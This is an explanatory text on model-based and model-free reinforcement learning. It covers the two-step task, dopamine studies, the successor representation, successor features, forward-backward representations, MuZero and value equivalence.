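Model-free and model-based learners differ only after rare transitions. Because people's choices are partly random, researchers measure how often they repeat their initial choice from the previous trial. If learning is purely model-free, only the reward affects this frequency. If it is purely model-based, a reward makes repetition more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one, which statisticians call an interaction between reward and transition.

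Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on 201 trials each and found both patterns. Participants repeated a choice more often after a reward (p < 0.00000001), and the interaction was also significant (p < 0.00005). The effect of reward was positive in 14 people, the interaction was positive in 10, and both were positive in 7.

Daw and colleagues also fitted a model that calculated both model-based and model-free values and took a weighted average of them. The median weight on the model-based values was 39%, and half of the participants had weights between 29% and 59%. These weights describe how strongly the model-based values influenced choices, not how often people planned.

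The model-free part of the mixture was more flexible than the learner in the table, which adjusts Q(A) using only the final reward. The Q-learner from the five rooms would adjust Q(A) only towards the current value of the state it reached. Daw and colleagues included a parameter, λ, that runs from 0 for the Q-learner's method to 1 for the table learner's method. Its median estimate was 0.57, so the model-free learning that best fitted people's choices blended the two methods.

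### Imitating a model-based learner

The argument from the two-step task holds only if a model-free learner cannot produce the interaction. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show two ways that it can.

Akam and colleagues first showed that planning hardly increases reward in the task. With the best parameter settings, their model-free agent got a reward on 55.8% of trials and their model-based agent on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same problem from its own simulations. Animals are unlikely to put effort into a strategy that gains them nothing, so Akam and colleagues studied a version with larger differences between good and bad choices. Common transitions had a probability of 80%, and each state had only one option. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the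 other 20%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. In this version, the model-based agent got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

But the purely model-free agent now showed the interaction too, because the combination of transition and reward is correlated with the preceding choice. The chance of a common transition followed by a reward is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the agent chooses the option that usually leads to the better state, and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it chooses the other. A rare transition without a reward is also four times as likely after the better choice, at 0.16 against 0.04. The model-free agent mostly makes the better choice when it already values that option much more highly, and it then tends to repeat the choice because of those earlier values. Akam and colleagues could correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was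 the better one.

*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise found that small changes to the task can make purely model-free agents produce the interaction. The pattern of repeated choices is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers first simulate both kinds of learner on their exact version of the task.

No such correction removes the other problem. Akam and colleagues built an agent that uses the result of the previous trial as a cue. There are four cues, because the agent may have ended up in X or Y, with or without a reward. For each cue, the agent learns separate values for A and B by trial and error. It eventually chooses A after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and B in the other two cases. These choices exactly match the model-based column of the table above, but the agent makes them using eight stored values.

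An outsider could work out from these eight values which state each option usually leads to, but the agent never predicts that state when it chooses. The Q-learner in the five rooms is similar, since an outsider can also recover the transitions from its values. Unlike that Q-learner, this agent passes what researchers had treated as a test of model use.

Another of their agents estimates which state currently gives more reward, based on where it has recently found rewards, and has a fixed rule linking each estimate to a choice. It behaves very much like a model-based agent. Its estimate is a state representation that tracks something hidden about the environment, but the agent doesn't predict where its actions lead. Both agents get more reward than the simple model-free agent, so a well-practised animal has an incentive to learn such strategies.

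One solution is to change the transitions during the experiment. If A starts to lead mostly to Y, the rule "after a reward in X, choose A" becomes wrong, and an agent with stored values has to relearn it. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used this design with mice. A more elaborate agent could still cope by learning a separate rule for each set of transitions. But to know which rule applied, it would have to track where each option currently led, which is already a small model of the transitions.

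The mouse study also found activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain, that predicted which state the animal's choice would lead to. This is closer to evidence of a represented model than any pattern of choices, because it concerns the prediction itself.

### What participants think the task is

Apparent model-free learning in people may also come from misunderstanding the task. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants much more detailed instructions, including a story that explained why each part of the task worked as it did. These participants made mostly model-based choices, with little if any sign of simple model-free learning.

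Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated purely model-based learners that misunderstood the task. Under the usual analysis, these learners appeared to combine model-based and model-free learning. The researchers found evidence that many real participants misunderstood the task in important ways. Part of the 61% model-free weight in the original experiment could therefore come from people who planned with the wrong model.

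Akam and colleagues' agents show that a learner may appear model-based without having a transition function. The simulations from 2020 show that a learner that appears model-free may have a faulty transition function. The usual analysis detects neither case because it compares people with only two learners, one that ignores the transitions and one with a correct model of them.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers another way planning might look model-free. A person could plan with whole action sequences, such as "A, then the symbol on the left", and choose the sequence that worked last time without reconsidering halfway through. The person would then repeat A after a reward even when the transition had been rare. The experiments distinguished this explanation from stored action values and found evidence that people use both action sequences and stored values.

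### A recurrent network with frozen weights

Researchers wrote the rules for all of these learners by hand. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, instead trained a neural network on the two-step task. The network was recurrent, meaning its activity at one step fed into the next. At each step it received its current observation and its previous action and reward. They trained it with an actor-critic algorithm, a model-free method that adjusts a policy (the actor) using errors in the reward predicted by a critic.

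The network played many separate episodes, and the rewards changed between and within them, so no fixed choice of A or B worked well for long. Training favoured weights that made the network respond usefully to recent results. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network, which could now adapt only through changes in its activity. Its choices still adjusted from trial to trial and showed the model-based pattern, in which a reward after a rare transition made the network less likely to repeat its initial choice.

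The label "model-free" tends to blur the difference between the two learning processes in this result. A model-free process changed the network's weights, but the resulting network learns within each episode by a different process, and its behaviour does not look model-free.

However, the behaviour alone does not establish what the frozen network computes. If the transitions stay the same throughout training, the network could learn to track which state is currently better and choose the option that goes with it, as Akam and colleagues' hidden-state agent does. Its activity would then represent which state is better, and the link between options and states would be built into its policy. To show that the network predicts where each option leads, researchers would need to change the transitions or examine the network's activity.

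### Prediction errors in the brain

If the brain had a separate model-free learner, researchers would expect to find it in the dopamine system. Many dopamine neurons respond to reward prediction errors, the differences between received and expected reward that temporal-difference methods use to update their values. In the standard account, the neurons send these errors to the striatum, where the signals make actions more or less likely to be repeated.

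Daw and colleagues tested this account by scanning the brains of their 17 participants during the two-step task. If the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, served a purely model-free learner, its activity would follow prediction errors calculated from model-free values, even in people whose choices were partly model-based. But adding model-based values improved the researchers' prediction of the activity. Participants who made more model-based choices also tended to have a more model-based signal, and one measure explained 28% of the variation in the other.

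This is puzzling because a planner does not need errors of this kind. It learns how likely each transition is and how much immediate reward each state gives, not how much total reward to expect. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain might use a model to calculate the errors and then train a model-free policy with them. The policy would store the actions selected by planning, so the brain could later take them without planning again. Dyna works in a similar way. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a recurrent network whose prediction errors also reflected model-based values. They propose that dopamine trains a recurrent network in the prefrontal cortex, and that the values this network learns to compute then shape the dopamine signal.

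The scans measure blood oxygen, which depends on other brain activity besides dopamine. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the model-based part of the signal might come from another source, such as input from the cortex.

The results of three drug studies are each hard to reconcile with a purely model-free role for dopamine. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues in which participants who took L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, made more model-based choices in a two-step task than those who took a placebo. In another study, patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, showed weaker model-based learning than healthy people when they were off their medication, and the medication reversed this. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021) found in *Dopamine enhances model-free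 credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* that dopamine can also help model-free learning indirectly, by strengthening model-based inferences about past events.

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes recordings from dopamine neurons in rats during a procedure called sensory preconditioning. The rats first learn that one neutral cue follows another, without any reward. The experimenters then pair the later cue with food. Afterwards, the dopamine neurons also respond to the earlier cue, although food has never directly followed it. A model-free learner would have had no reward from which to learn that cue's value. The rats seem to combine what they learned about the order of the cues with what they learned about the food.

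In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues controlled the dopamine neurons directly. Their rats first learned that one cue predicted a target cue, again without food. The researchers then presented a new cue together with the first before the target. Rats normally learn little about the new cue, because the first already predicts the target. But when the researchers briefly activated dopamine neurons at the start of the target, the rats learned that the new cue predicted it too. After the rats learned that the target predicted food, the new cue alone sent them looking for food, and they did so less after the food had been devalued.

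Critics suggested that the dopamine had simply given the new cue a value of its own. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* tested this by measuring the learned associations and the cues' value separately. Artificial dopamine signals led the rats to learn the associations, but there was no evidence that the signals also added value to the cues.

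These experiments show that dopamine can help an animal learn which events follow which, and that is part of what a transition function contains. They do not show a world model in the sense used here, because they do not involve choosing between actions. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* comes closer, since it links dopamine signals to what mice have learned about their own actions as well as about cues.

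### Are there two systems?

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argue that researchers have been too confident in treating model-based and model-free algorithms as two parts of the mind. The labels describe families of algorithms, and a person's choices in a task depend on many processes that do not fit neatly into either, such as working memory and the ability to work out which features of a situation matter. An experiment that sorts all behaviour into two categories will still assign each of these processes to one of them. For example, changing only what one of Akam and colleagues' model-free agents treated as its current state changed how the standard analysis classified it.

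*Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* adds that psychologists disagree about what the terms mean. Some define model-free control as direct links between situations and responses, and others define it as stored values. A pure stimulus-response link produces an action without any estimate of reward, while a Q-learner compares such estimates every time it chooses.

Defenders of the distinction can accept much of this. Dolan and Dayan describe model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum, and Daw and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a separate model-free learner. The strongest reason to keep some distinction is that damage to one brain region makes rats insensitive to devaluation, while damage to another keeps them sensitive even after long training. A single process that varied only in strength would not easily explain these opposite effects.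 But the lesion results show only that different circuits support flexible and inflexible behaviour, not whether either circuit runs anything like Q-learning or a search through a model.

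## The successor representation, between the two

An animal could pass a devaluation test without searching through a model if it had learned where its usual behaviour leads. In 1993, Peter Dayan described a way to learn this, which he called the successor representation. It splits the value of a state into how often the agent will visit each state in future and how much reward each state gives, and the agent learns these separately.

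### Counting future visits

The successor representation is a table M with one row and one column for each state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ if the agent starts in s and follows its current policy, with later visits discounted the same way as later rewards. The starting state counts as the first visit.

Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy. The probabilities for two moves are then P², and for three moves P³, so

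M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

Multiplying this sum by I − γP cancels every term except I, which gives the short form

M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

Now let r list the average reward that the agent gets on its next move from each state. As *Reward Bases* shows, the usual definition of value is r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, and taking r outside the brackets leaves

V = Mr.

The value of a state is therefore the number of discounted visits to each state times the reward there, added up over all states.

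A row for each state is not enough to choose an action. The agent would also have to know which state each action leads to, and it would then be using part of a transition function. It can avoid this by keeping a row for each action in each state. In the five rooms, the reward comes on entering a room, so it is easiest to start counting with the first room that the agent enters. If it goes Right from room 1, it enters room 3 at once and room 5 one step later. The row for this move has a 1 for room 3, 0.9 for room 5 and 0 elsewhere, so

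Q(1, Right) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The row for Left has a 1 for room 2 and 0.9 for room 4, which gives a Q-value of 9. The planner and the Q-learner reached the same Q-values.

### A model-free rule for learning predictions

An agent can compute M from P, but it can also learn M directly by temporal-difference learning. After each move from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

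Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and 0 everywhere else. The rule has the same form as the Q-learning rule, but with a visit in place of the reward and no maximum over actions. Each column of M is in effect a value function for an imaginary reward of 1 in one state.

The five-room example shows how close the two rules are. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, all entries start at zero, and the agent repeatedly walks from room 1 through room 3 to room 5. In the row for going Right, the entry for room 5 is 0 after the first walk, 0.225 after the second and 0.45 after the third, and it approaches 0.9 with more walks. These values are exactly a tenth of the Q-learner's values for Left on its first walks to the reward of 10. Knowledge of room 5 spreads backwards one room at a time, as knowledge of the reward did.

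Learning therefore looks model-free. The agent learns from one real move at a time, stores no transition function and does no search. To choose an action, it does one multiplication per state and adds up the results. But the table contains predictions about states, and Russek and colleagues call learning it this way "arguably not really model-free", since M is a kind of long-run transition model.

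Here too, whether the method counts as "model-free" depends on the definition. It is model-free by design, because it has no explicit transition function, but not by memory use. A table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state has S²A entries, as many as the full transition function.

### Which changes the agent can adjust to

Suppose room 5 now gives 20, and the agent learns this by starting in room 3. It changes one number, its record of the reward in room 5. The row for going Right still correctly has 0.9 for room 5, so Q(1, Right) immediately becomes 0.9 × 20 = 18. The agent goes Right the next time it is in room 1, as the planner does.

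If rooms 2 and 3 swap destinations instead, the agent fails. Starting in these rooms corrects their rows, but the rule only updates the rows for moves the agent has just made, so the rows for Left and Right in room 1 still hold the old expected visits. Q(1, Left) is still 9, so the agent goes Left and collects 1. As the agent repeats this mistake, the value of Left falls only towards 0.9, which is also the agent's outdated value for Right, so it has no reason to switch until it explores Right.

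Russek and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the agent in larger mazes. After exploring a maze with no reward, the agent went straight to a reward that was then placed there. But when a barrier blocked its usual path, it walked up to the barrier instead of taking a detour. No learning rate or other settings enabled it to take the detour.

They also describe a third test, policy revaluation, in which only rewards change and the agent still fails. Suppose room 3 has a second door, which leads to a room 6 with no reward. The agent has learned to take the door to room 5, so its row for going Right from room 1 has 0 for room 6. Then the reward in room 6 rises to 20. The agent can discover this from room 3 and prefer the second door there, but its value for going Right from room 1 is still 0.9, while a planner would calculate 18. The agent's value is wrong because its stored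 visits assume the old policy, which the new reward has made a bad one.

### Recovering the transitions

Since M is the inverse of I − γP, an outsider who has the exact table and knows the discount factor can compute

P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ.

The inverse always exists when there are finitely many states. P is less than the transition function, however. Each of its entries is an average over the policy's choices:

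P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Suppose the agent goes Left and Right equally often in room 1. The row of M for room 1 then has 1 for room 1 itself, 0.45 each for rooms 2 and 3, and 0.405 each for rooms 4 and 5. Inverting M shows that half of the agent's moves from room 1 lead to room 2 and half to room 3. It does not show whether Left leads to room 2 and Right to room 3, or the reverse, or whether each door leads to either room at random. If the policy always goes Left, M contains nothing about where Right leads from room 1.

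A table with separate rows for actions keeps this information. Russek and colleagues define a version, H, that counts future visits to each state-action pair. Inverting H gives the probability that one pair follows another, and summing these probabilities over the actions available in the next state gives the transition function, P(s′ | s, a). This works only if the agent has tried every action. An agent that learns H accurately therefore has a recoverable model of its environment, even though it never stores one-step transition probabilities.

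Inversion also requires the rows to be consistent with one another, which they may not be while the agent is still learning. After the swap in the five rooms, the rows for rooms 2 and 3 are current and those for room 1 are outdated. The same calculation then gives impossible probabilities for where Right leads: 1 for room 3, 0.9 for room 5, and −0.9 for room 4.

### The world, or the world under one policy

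*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations from actions, whatever the actions are. An agent model predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts the observations and actions that occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment. If the agent sees the full state and follows a fixed policy, the joint model reduces to the table P. M adds up P's predictions over time, so it is a long-run summary of a joint model.

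The joint model can be much smaller than the environment model. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment has a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state by a fair coin toss, a second leaves it unchanged, and the agent gets an unreliable reading of the state after each action. An environment model needs infinitely many states, because it has to allow for any number of readings between resets, and each reading makes the estimate of the hidden state more or less certain. But if the agent never takes the second action more than twice in a row, the joint model needs only five states. A compact model learned from an agent's own behaviour may therefore describe only the part of the environment that this behaviour reaches.

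In the terms used here, M is not a world model, because it predicts what will happen but not what follows from each action. The version with a row for each action comes closer. It predicts what follows from going Right if the agent then behaves as usual. The agent uses these predictions to choose, so the model is represented as well as recoverable. Policy revaluation, however, requires working out the result of going Right and then doing something unusual, which the agent cannot do with the stored rows alone.

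### People adjust better to changed rewards

Reward revaluation cannot distinguish an agent with a successor representation from a planner, and neither can the two-step task, because its transition probabilities never change. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues therefore compared reward and transition revaluation in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes their design, which used two sequences of three stimuli.

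In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games. Participants watched the sequences and made no choices that affected them. They rated on a continuous scale which starting image they preferred, once after learning both sequences and again after seeing the shortened ones. Besides the two kinds of change, the experiment included a control condition in which nothing changed. The researchers measured how far the ratings moved towards the image that was now better.

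The ratings moved further after a change in rewards than after a change in transitions (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also moved much further after a change in transitions than after no change (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). No single method discussed so far predicts both results:

| Method | After changed rewards | After changed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning of values | no adjustment | no adjustment |
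| Planning with a one-step model | full adjustment | full adjustment |
| Mixture of these two | partial adjustment | equal partial adjustment |
| Successor representation | full adjustment | no adjustment |
| Successor representation and planning together | full adjustment | partial adjustment |

The last row fits best. Participants also took longer to give their final rating after a change in transitions than after a change in rewards (t(57) = 2.08, p < 0.05). This difference is expected if people mostly rely on stored predictions and do some extra computation when these are out of date, although it is only just significant.

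The comparison with planning assumes that people learn new rewards and new transitions equally well. A planner that learned new transitions more slowly than new rewards would also do worse after a change in transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* reports simulations of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the 2017 experiment, participants did not learn the new rewards any sooner than the new transitions, which counts against the explanation that they were planning but learned transitions more slowly.

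Momennejad and colleagues also designed their second experiment to address the possibility that participants learn transitions slowly. Participants made choices as they moved through the rooms of a castle, and the conditions included policy revaluation. Only rewards change in that condition, so outdated predictions can cause a failure but slow learning of transitions cannot. Participants again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

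### A predictive map in the hippocampus

A different kind of evidence comes from recordings in the hippocampus, where many cells, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers have usually interpreted these cells as a map of space. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that the map is predictive. In their account, a place cell stands for one location, and its activity reflects how often and how soon the animal can expect to be there. The cell's activity across the maze would then correspond to a column of M.

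The two accounts make different predictions when an animal always runs along a track in the same direction. A cell that only signals location should fire equally before and after its preferred spot. A column of M has high values before the spot and low values after it, because an animal that has just passed will not be back for a while. Consistent with this, earlier recordings had found that the area in which a place cell fires stretches backwards along the track with experience. The predictive account also explains why the activity of place cells depends on rewards and on the animal's habits, since both affect where the animal goes next.

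Stachenfeld and colleagues extended the idea to grid cells, which lie in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and fire at regularly spaced locations. They argued that these cells encode a compressed version of the table, which would reduce noise in the predictions and bring out structure at several scales. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* presents a spiking-neuron model of how a brain could learn such a table during movement and replay.

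This research supports the view that the hippocampus represents something like expected future visits, but it does not show that the brain multiplies these visits by rewards to make choices. Because M depends on the policy, such a predictive map would describe the animal's movements through a place as much as the place itself.

### Repairing stale predictions by replay

People in the 2017 experiments partly adjusted to changed transitions, and some animals can take detours, so a successor representation learned only from real moves cannot fully explain their behavior. Russek and colleagues simulated two ways to keep its predictions up to date.

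In the first, the agent stores one-step transitions and its own past policy, and it recomputes M from them before each choice. This agent takes the detour, because the new barrier immediately affects every row of M. It still fails policy revaluation, because M still reflects its past policy. Russek and colleagues imposed this limit deliberately, because they assumed that the brain predicts future states before it evaluates them and so cannot use the rewards to revise the policy while it makes the predictions.

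The second, SR-Dyna, is a version of Dyna that updates visits instead of values. It stores its past moves and replays them between choices, applying the temporal-difference rule to H each time. When it replays a move, it assumes it will next take the best action under the current rewards, whatever it did originally.

After the swap in the five rooms, the agent can replay its old moves from room 1, which are still accurate. At a learning rate of 0.5, one replay of each move halves the outdated entries and brings both Left and Right to 4.95. After a second replay of each, Right is worth 6.975 and Left 2.925, so the agent goes Right without having left room 1 since the change.

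In the simulations, SR-Dyna passed all three tests when it had enough replay, including policy revaluation after 10,000 replayed moves. With too little replay, SR-Dyna passed only reward revaluation, and an ordinary Dyna agent passed none of the tests.

| Agent | Changed rewards | Changed transitions | Changed best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor representation learned from real moves | pass | fail | fail |
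| Successor representation recomputed before each choice | pass | pass | fail |
| SR-Dyna with little replay | pass | fail | fail |
| SR-Dyna with enough replay | pass | pass | pass |
| Dyna with little replay | fail | fail | fail |
| Dyna with enough replay | pass | pass | pass |
| Planner | pass | pass | pass |

Researchers could therefore test whether people use SR-Dyna by shortening rest periods or filling them with a distracting task. If people do use it, this should make them worse at adjusting to changed transitions but not to changed rewards. If they instead plan by searching at the moment of choice, distraction or time pressure at that moment should impair their choices.

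### Successor features

A table with a column for every state is impractical in large environments. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with features. They assume that the reward for any move is a weighted sum of features φ, with weights w. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. Therefore

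Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀw

and a new task only requires new weights. For example, the features might be food and water, and the weights might change with how hungry or thirsty the animal is. If there is one feature for every possible transition, the method reduces to a form of the original successor representation.

The features still describe a single policy, so Barreto and colleagues let the agent keep a library of policies, each with its own successor features. For a new task, the agent computes every policy's Q-values and takes the action with the highest Q-value under any policy. They call this generalized policy improvement and prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. If the stored Q-values are off by at most ε, the resulting policy can be worse than the best one in the library by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

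This can solve the problem with room 6. If the library contains a policy that goes from room 3 to room 6, that policy's features for going Right include a discounted visit to room 6, so the agent computes 18 as soon as the reward changes. If no policy in the library goes there, the agent still fails. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as one of the method's two main limits. The features let the agent quickly evaluate known policies for a new reward, but they do not directly give the best policy. The other limit is that someone must choose the features in advance and may leave out something important.

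Changed transitions also remain a problem, because the stored features no longer hold when the dynamics change. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) lists fixed dynamics as one of the method's two premises. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) relax this premise for environments in which both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their guarantee for generalized policy improvement weakens as the new transitions differ more from the old ones, and it reduces to the existing guarantee when the transitions are the same.

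### Forward-backward representations

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) try to remove the need for a library and hand-picked features. Their agent first explores without reward. Once someone specifies a reward, the agent should immediately follow the best policy for it, without planning.

They use a whole family of policies, each identified by a list z of d numbers. Let M_z be the table of discounted visits from each pair of a state and an action to every other pair under policy z. The agent learns two functions, a forward one, F, and a backward one, B, such that

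M_z = F_zᵀB.

F describes where the agent will go from a state and action, and B describes how a state and action can be reached. For a reward r, the Q-values of policy z are

Q_z = M_z r = F_zᵀBr.

The agent now sets z = Br, so Q_z = F_zᵀz. Touati and Ollivier define policy z as the one that always takes the action with the highest entry in F_zᵀz. For this z, those entries are the policy's own Q-values, so the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Its Q-values therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, and the policy is optimal for r.

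If the agent has learned F and B perfectly, a new reward in room 6 is no longer a problem, because it changes z, which selects a different policy and the visits that go with it. Touati and Ollivier demonstrated the method in mazes, Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies it to humanoid control. Its agent trains in a simulator without rewards, using motion-capture data, and can then follow a movement or maximise a reward without further training.

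Whether one representation can serve every reward depends on its size, d. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact solution needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. With a smaller d, some rewards always produce arbitrarily large errors in the optimal Q-values. In continuous environments, no finite d is enough. Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged part of this limitation. Their agent loses information about the reward by compressing it into d numbers, which in practice blurs rewards that are close together.

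Zheng and colleagues also point out that training is circular, because the policies depend on F and F has to predict those policies' visits. They could not show that the process settles on the right answer, and it struggled to do so in small test problems. Their alternative learns only the visits of the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent computes that policy's Q-values and takes the action with the highest value. This improves on the old policy by one step and isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, but across ten simulated control tasks it performed 24% better on average than the original method.

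*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) also notes that for some objectives the best policy acts at random, and the original method may not find it. Like any other stored visits, F and B also become outdated when the transitions change. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) addresses this by adding a network that encodes the current dynamics from a sequence of experience, so the predictions can depend on those dynamics.

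Touati and Ollivier describe their representation as "akin to a model of the environment, without synthesizing state trajectories". It predicts what follows from each action, and under many policies instead of one. But the agent stores only long-run totals, and with a small d it stores them in compressed form. The compressed table has no inverse, so an outsider cannot recover the transition function with the formula that works for an exact table. The function may still be recoverable another way, since Letcher and colleagues count successor features and forward-backward learning among the kinds of multi-goal training that could make the dynamics recoverable from Q-values.

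## Models that need only predict value: MuZero

Unlike Touati and Ollivier's agent, MuZero generates sequences of future states, one action at a time, but these states need not correspond to anything in the real environment. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero searches through future positions with a simulator that follows the rules exactly. MuZero starts without the rules and learns a replacement for the simulator, so it can also play Atari games.

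### The model and the search

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The encoder h turns the observations so far into a latent state s⁰, which is an array of numbers. In Atari, its input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and it outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which gives a probability for each action. By applying g repeatedly, the agent can follow any sequence of hypothetical actions without a new observation. The number k counts these imagined steps.

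Before each move, MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each simulation starts from s⁰ and moves down the tree until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried there. It then applies g and f once, adds the new latent state to the tree, and uses the predicted rewards and value to update the average Q-value of every action on the path. On the way down, it always takes the action with the highest score:

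Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is scaled between 0 and 1, and P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that f gives the action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N(s) is the total for all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. After 100 visits to a state, an untried action gets a bonus of about 6.3 if its prior is 0.5, but only about 0.13 if its prior is 0.01. The search therefore spends little time on actions to which the policy gives a low probability.

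MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The more often the search had tried a move, the more likely MuZero was to play it. This is decision-time planning, unlike Dyna's background planning.

### What the training rewards

To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of its own past play, encodes the first situation, and applies g to the next five actions that it really took. The loss adds up three errors at every step:

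loss = Σ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ]

Each ℓ measures the mismatch between a target and a prediction. The reward target u is the reward that the agent actually received. The policy target π is the share of visits that the tree search gave each action at that point in the game, so the policy learns to imitate the search. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's discounted value estimate for the situation after them. (A further term discourages large weights.)

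MuZero's loss has no term that compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the agent's next observation, or that asks the network to reconstruct a board or a screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The search doesn't even have to follow the rules of Go, because MuZero excludes illegal moves only in the real position at the top of the search tree and can search past the end of a game. In practice, the policy soon learns to give illegal moves low probabilities, and the network learns to keep predicting the final result after a game ends.

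This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceed it in Go. It also outscored R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theory of models like this one. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

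(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. Applying the operator again and again, from any starting function, leads to the true values of the policy. A model with its own rewards and transition function has its own operator, written T̃_π. Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of functions. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and V if

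T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

For planning that involves only these policies and functions, the model is then as good as the real environment, whatever else it gets wrong.

Every policy or function added to the sets is a further condition, so the set of equivalent models can shrink but never grow. If the rewards are known, Grimm and colleagues prove that m policies and k functions leave at most

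S(SA − mk)

dimensions of freedom in the transition function of an environment with S states and A actions. The policies and functions must be linearly independent, which roughly means that none of them is redundant given the others.

Suppose an environment has five states and two actions, and one policy always takes the first action while another always takes the second. The limit starts at 50 and falls by 10 with each new function, so after five functions only the true transition function is left. With just the first policy, the limit never falls below 25, however many functions there are, because the conditions contain no information about the second action. Similarly, a successor representation contains no information about a door the agent never uses.

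An agent with limited capacity has a reason to learn much less than the true model. In small test environments, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity.

A planner also does not need correct updates for every conceivable function. In Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, the condition covers only the values of policies. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to Π if

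ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value function of the policy in the model and v_π its value function in the environment. Many different models can satisfy this condition even when Π contains every policy.

Any of them is still good enough for optimal planning, provided Π includes all deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state). The proof is short. Let π̃ be the best deterministic policy in the model and π* the best one in the environment. In every state,

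v_π̃ = ṽ_π̃ ≥ ṽ_π* = v_π*.

The two equalities hold because the model gives both policies their correct values, and the inequality holds because π̃ is the best policy in the model. So π̃ is also optimal in the environment.

One such model, from Grimm and colleagues, let the agent move diagonally in a grid divided into four rooms, which the real grid did not allow. The model's errors cancelled out, so it still gave the right value for every policy. The errors of the one-feature linear model in the five rooms also cancelled out, but that model had to give the right value for only one policy.

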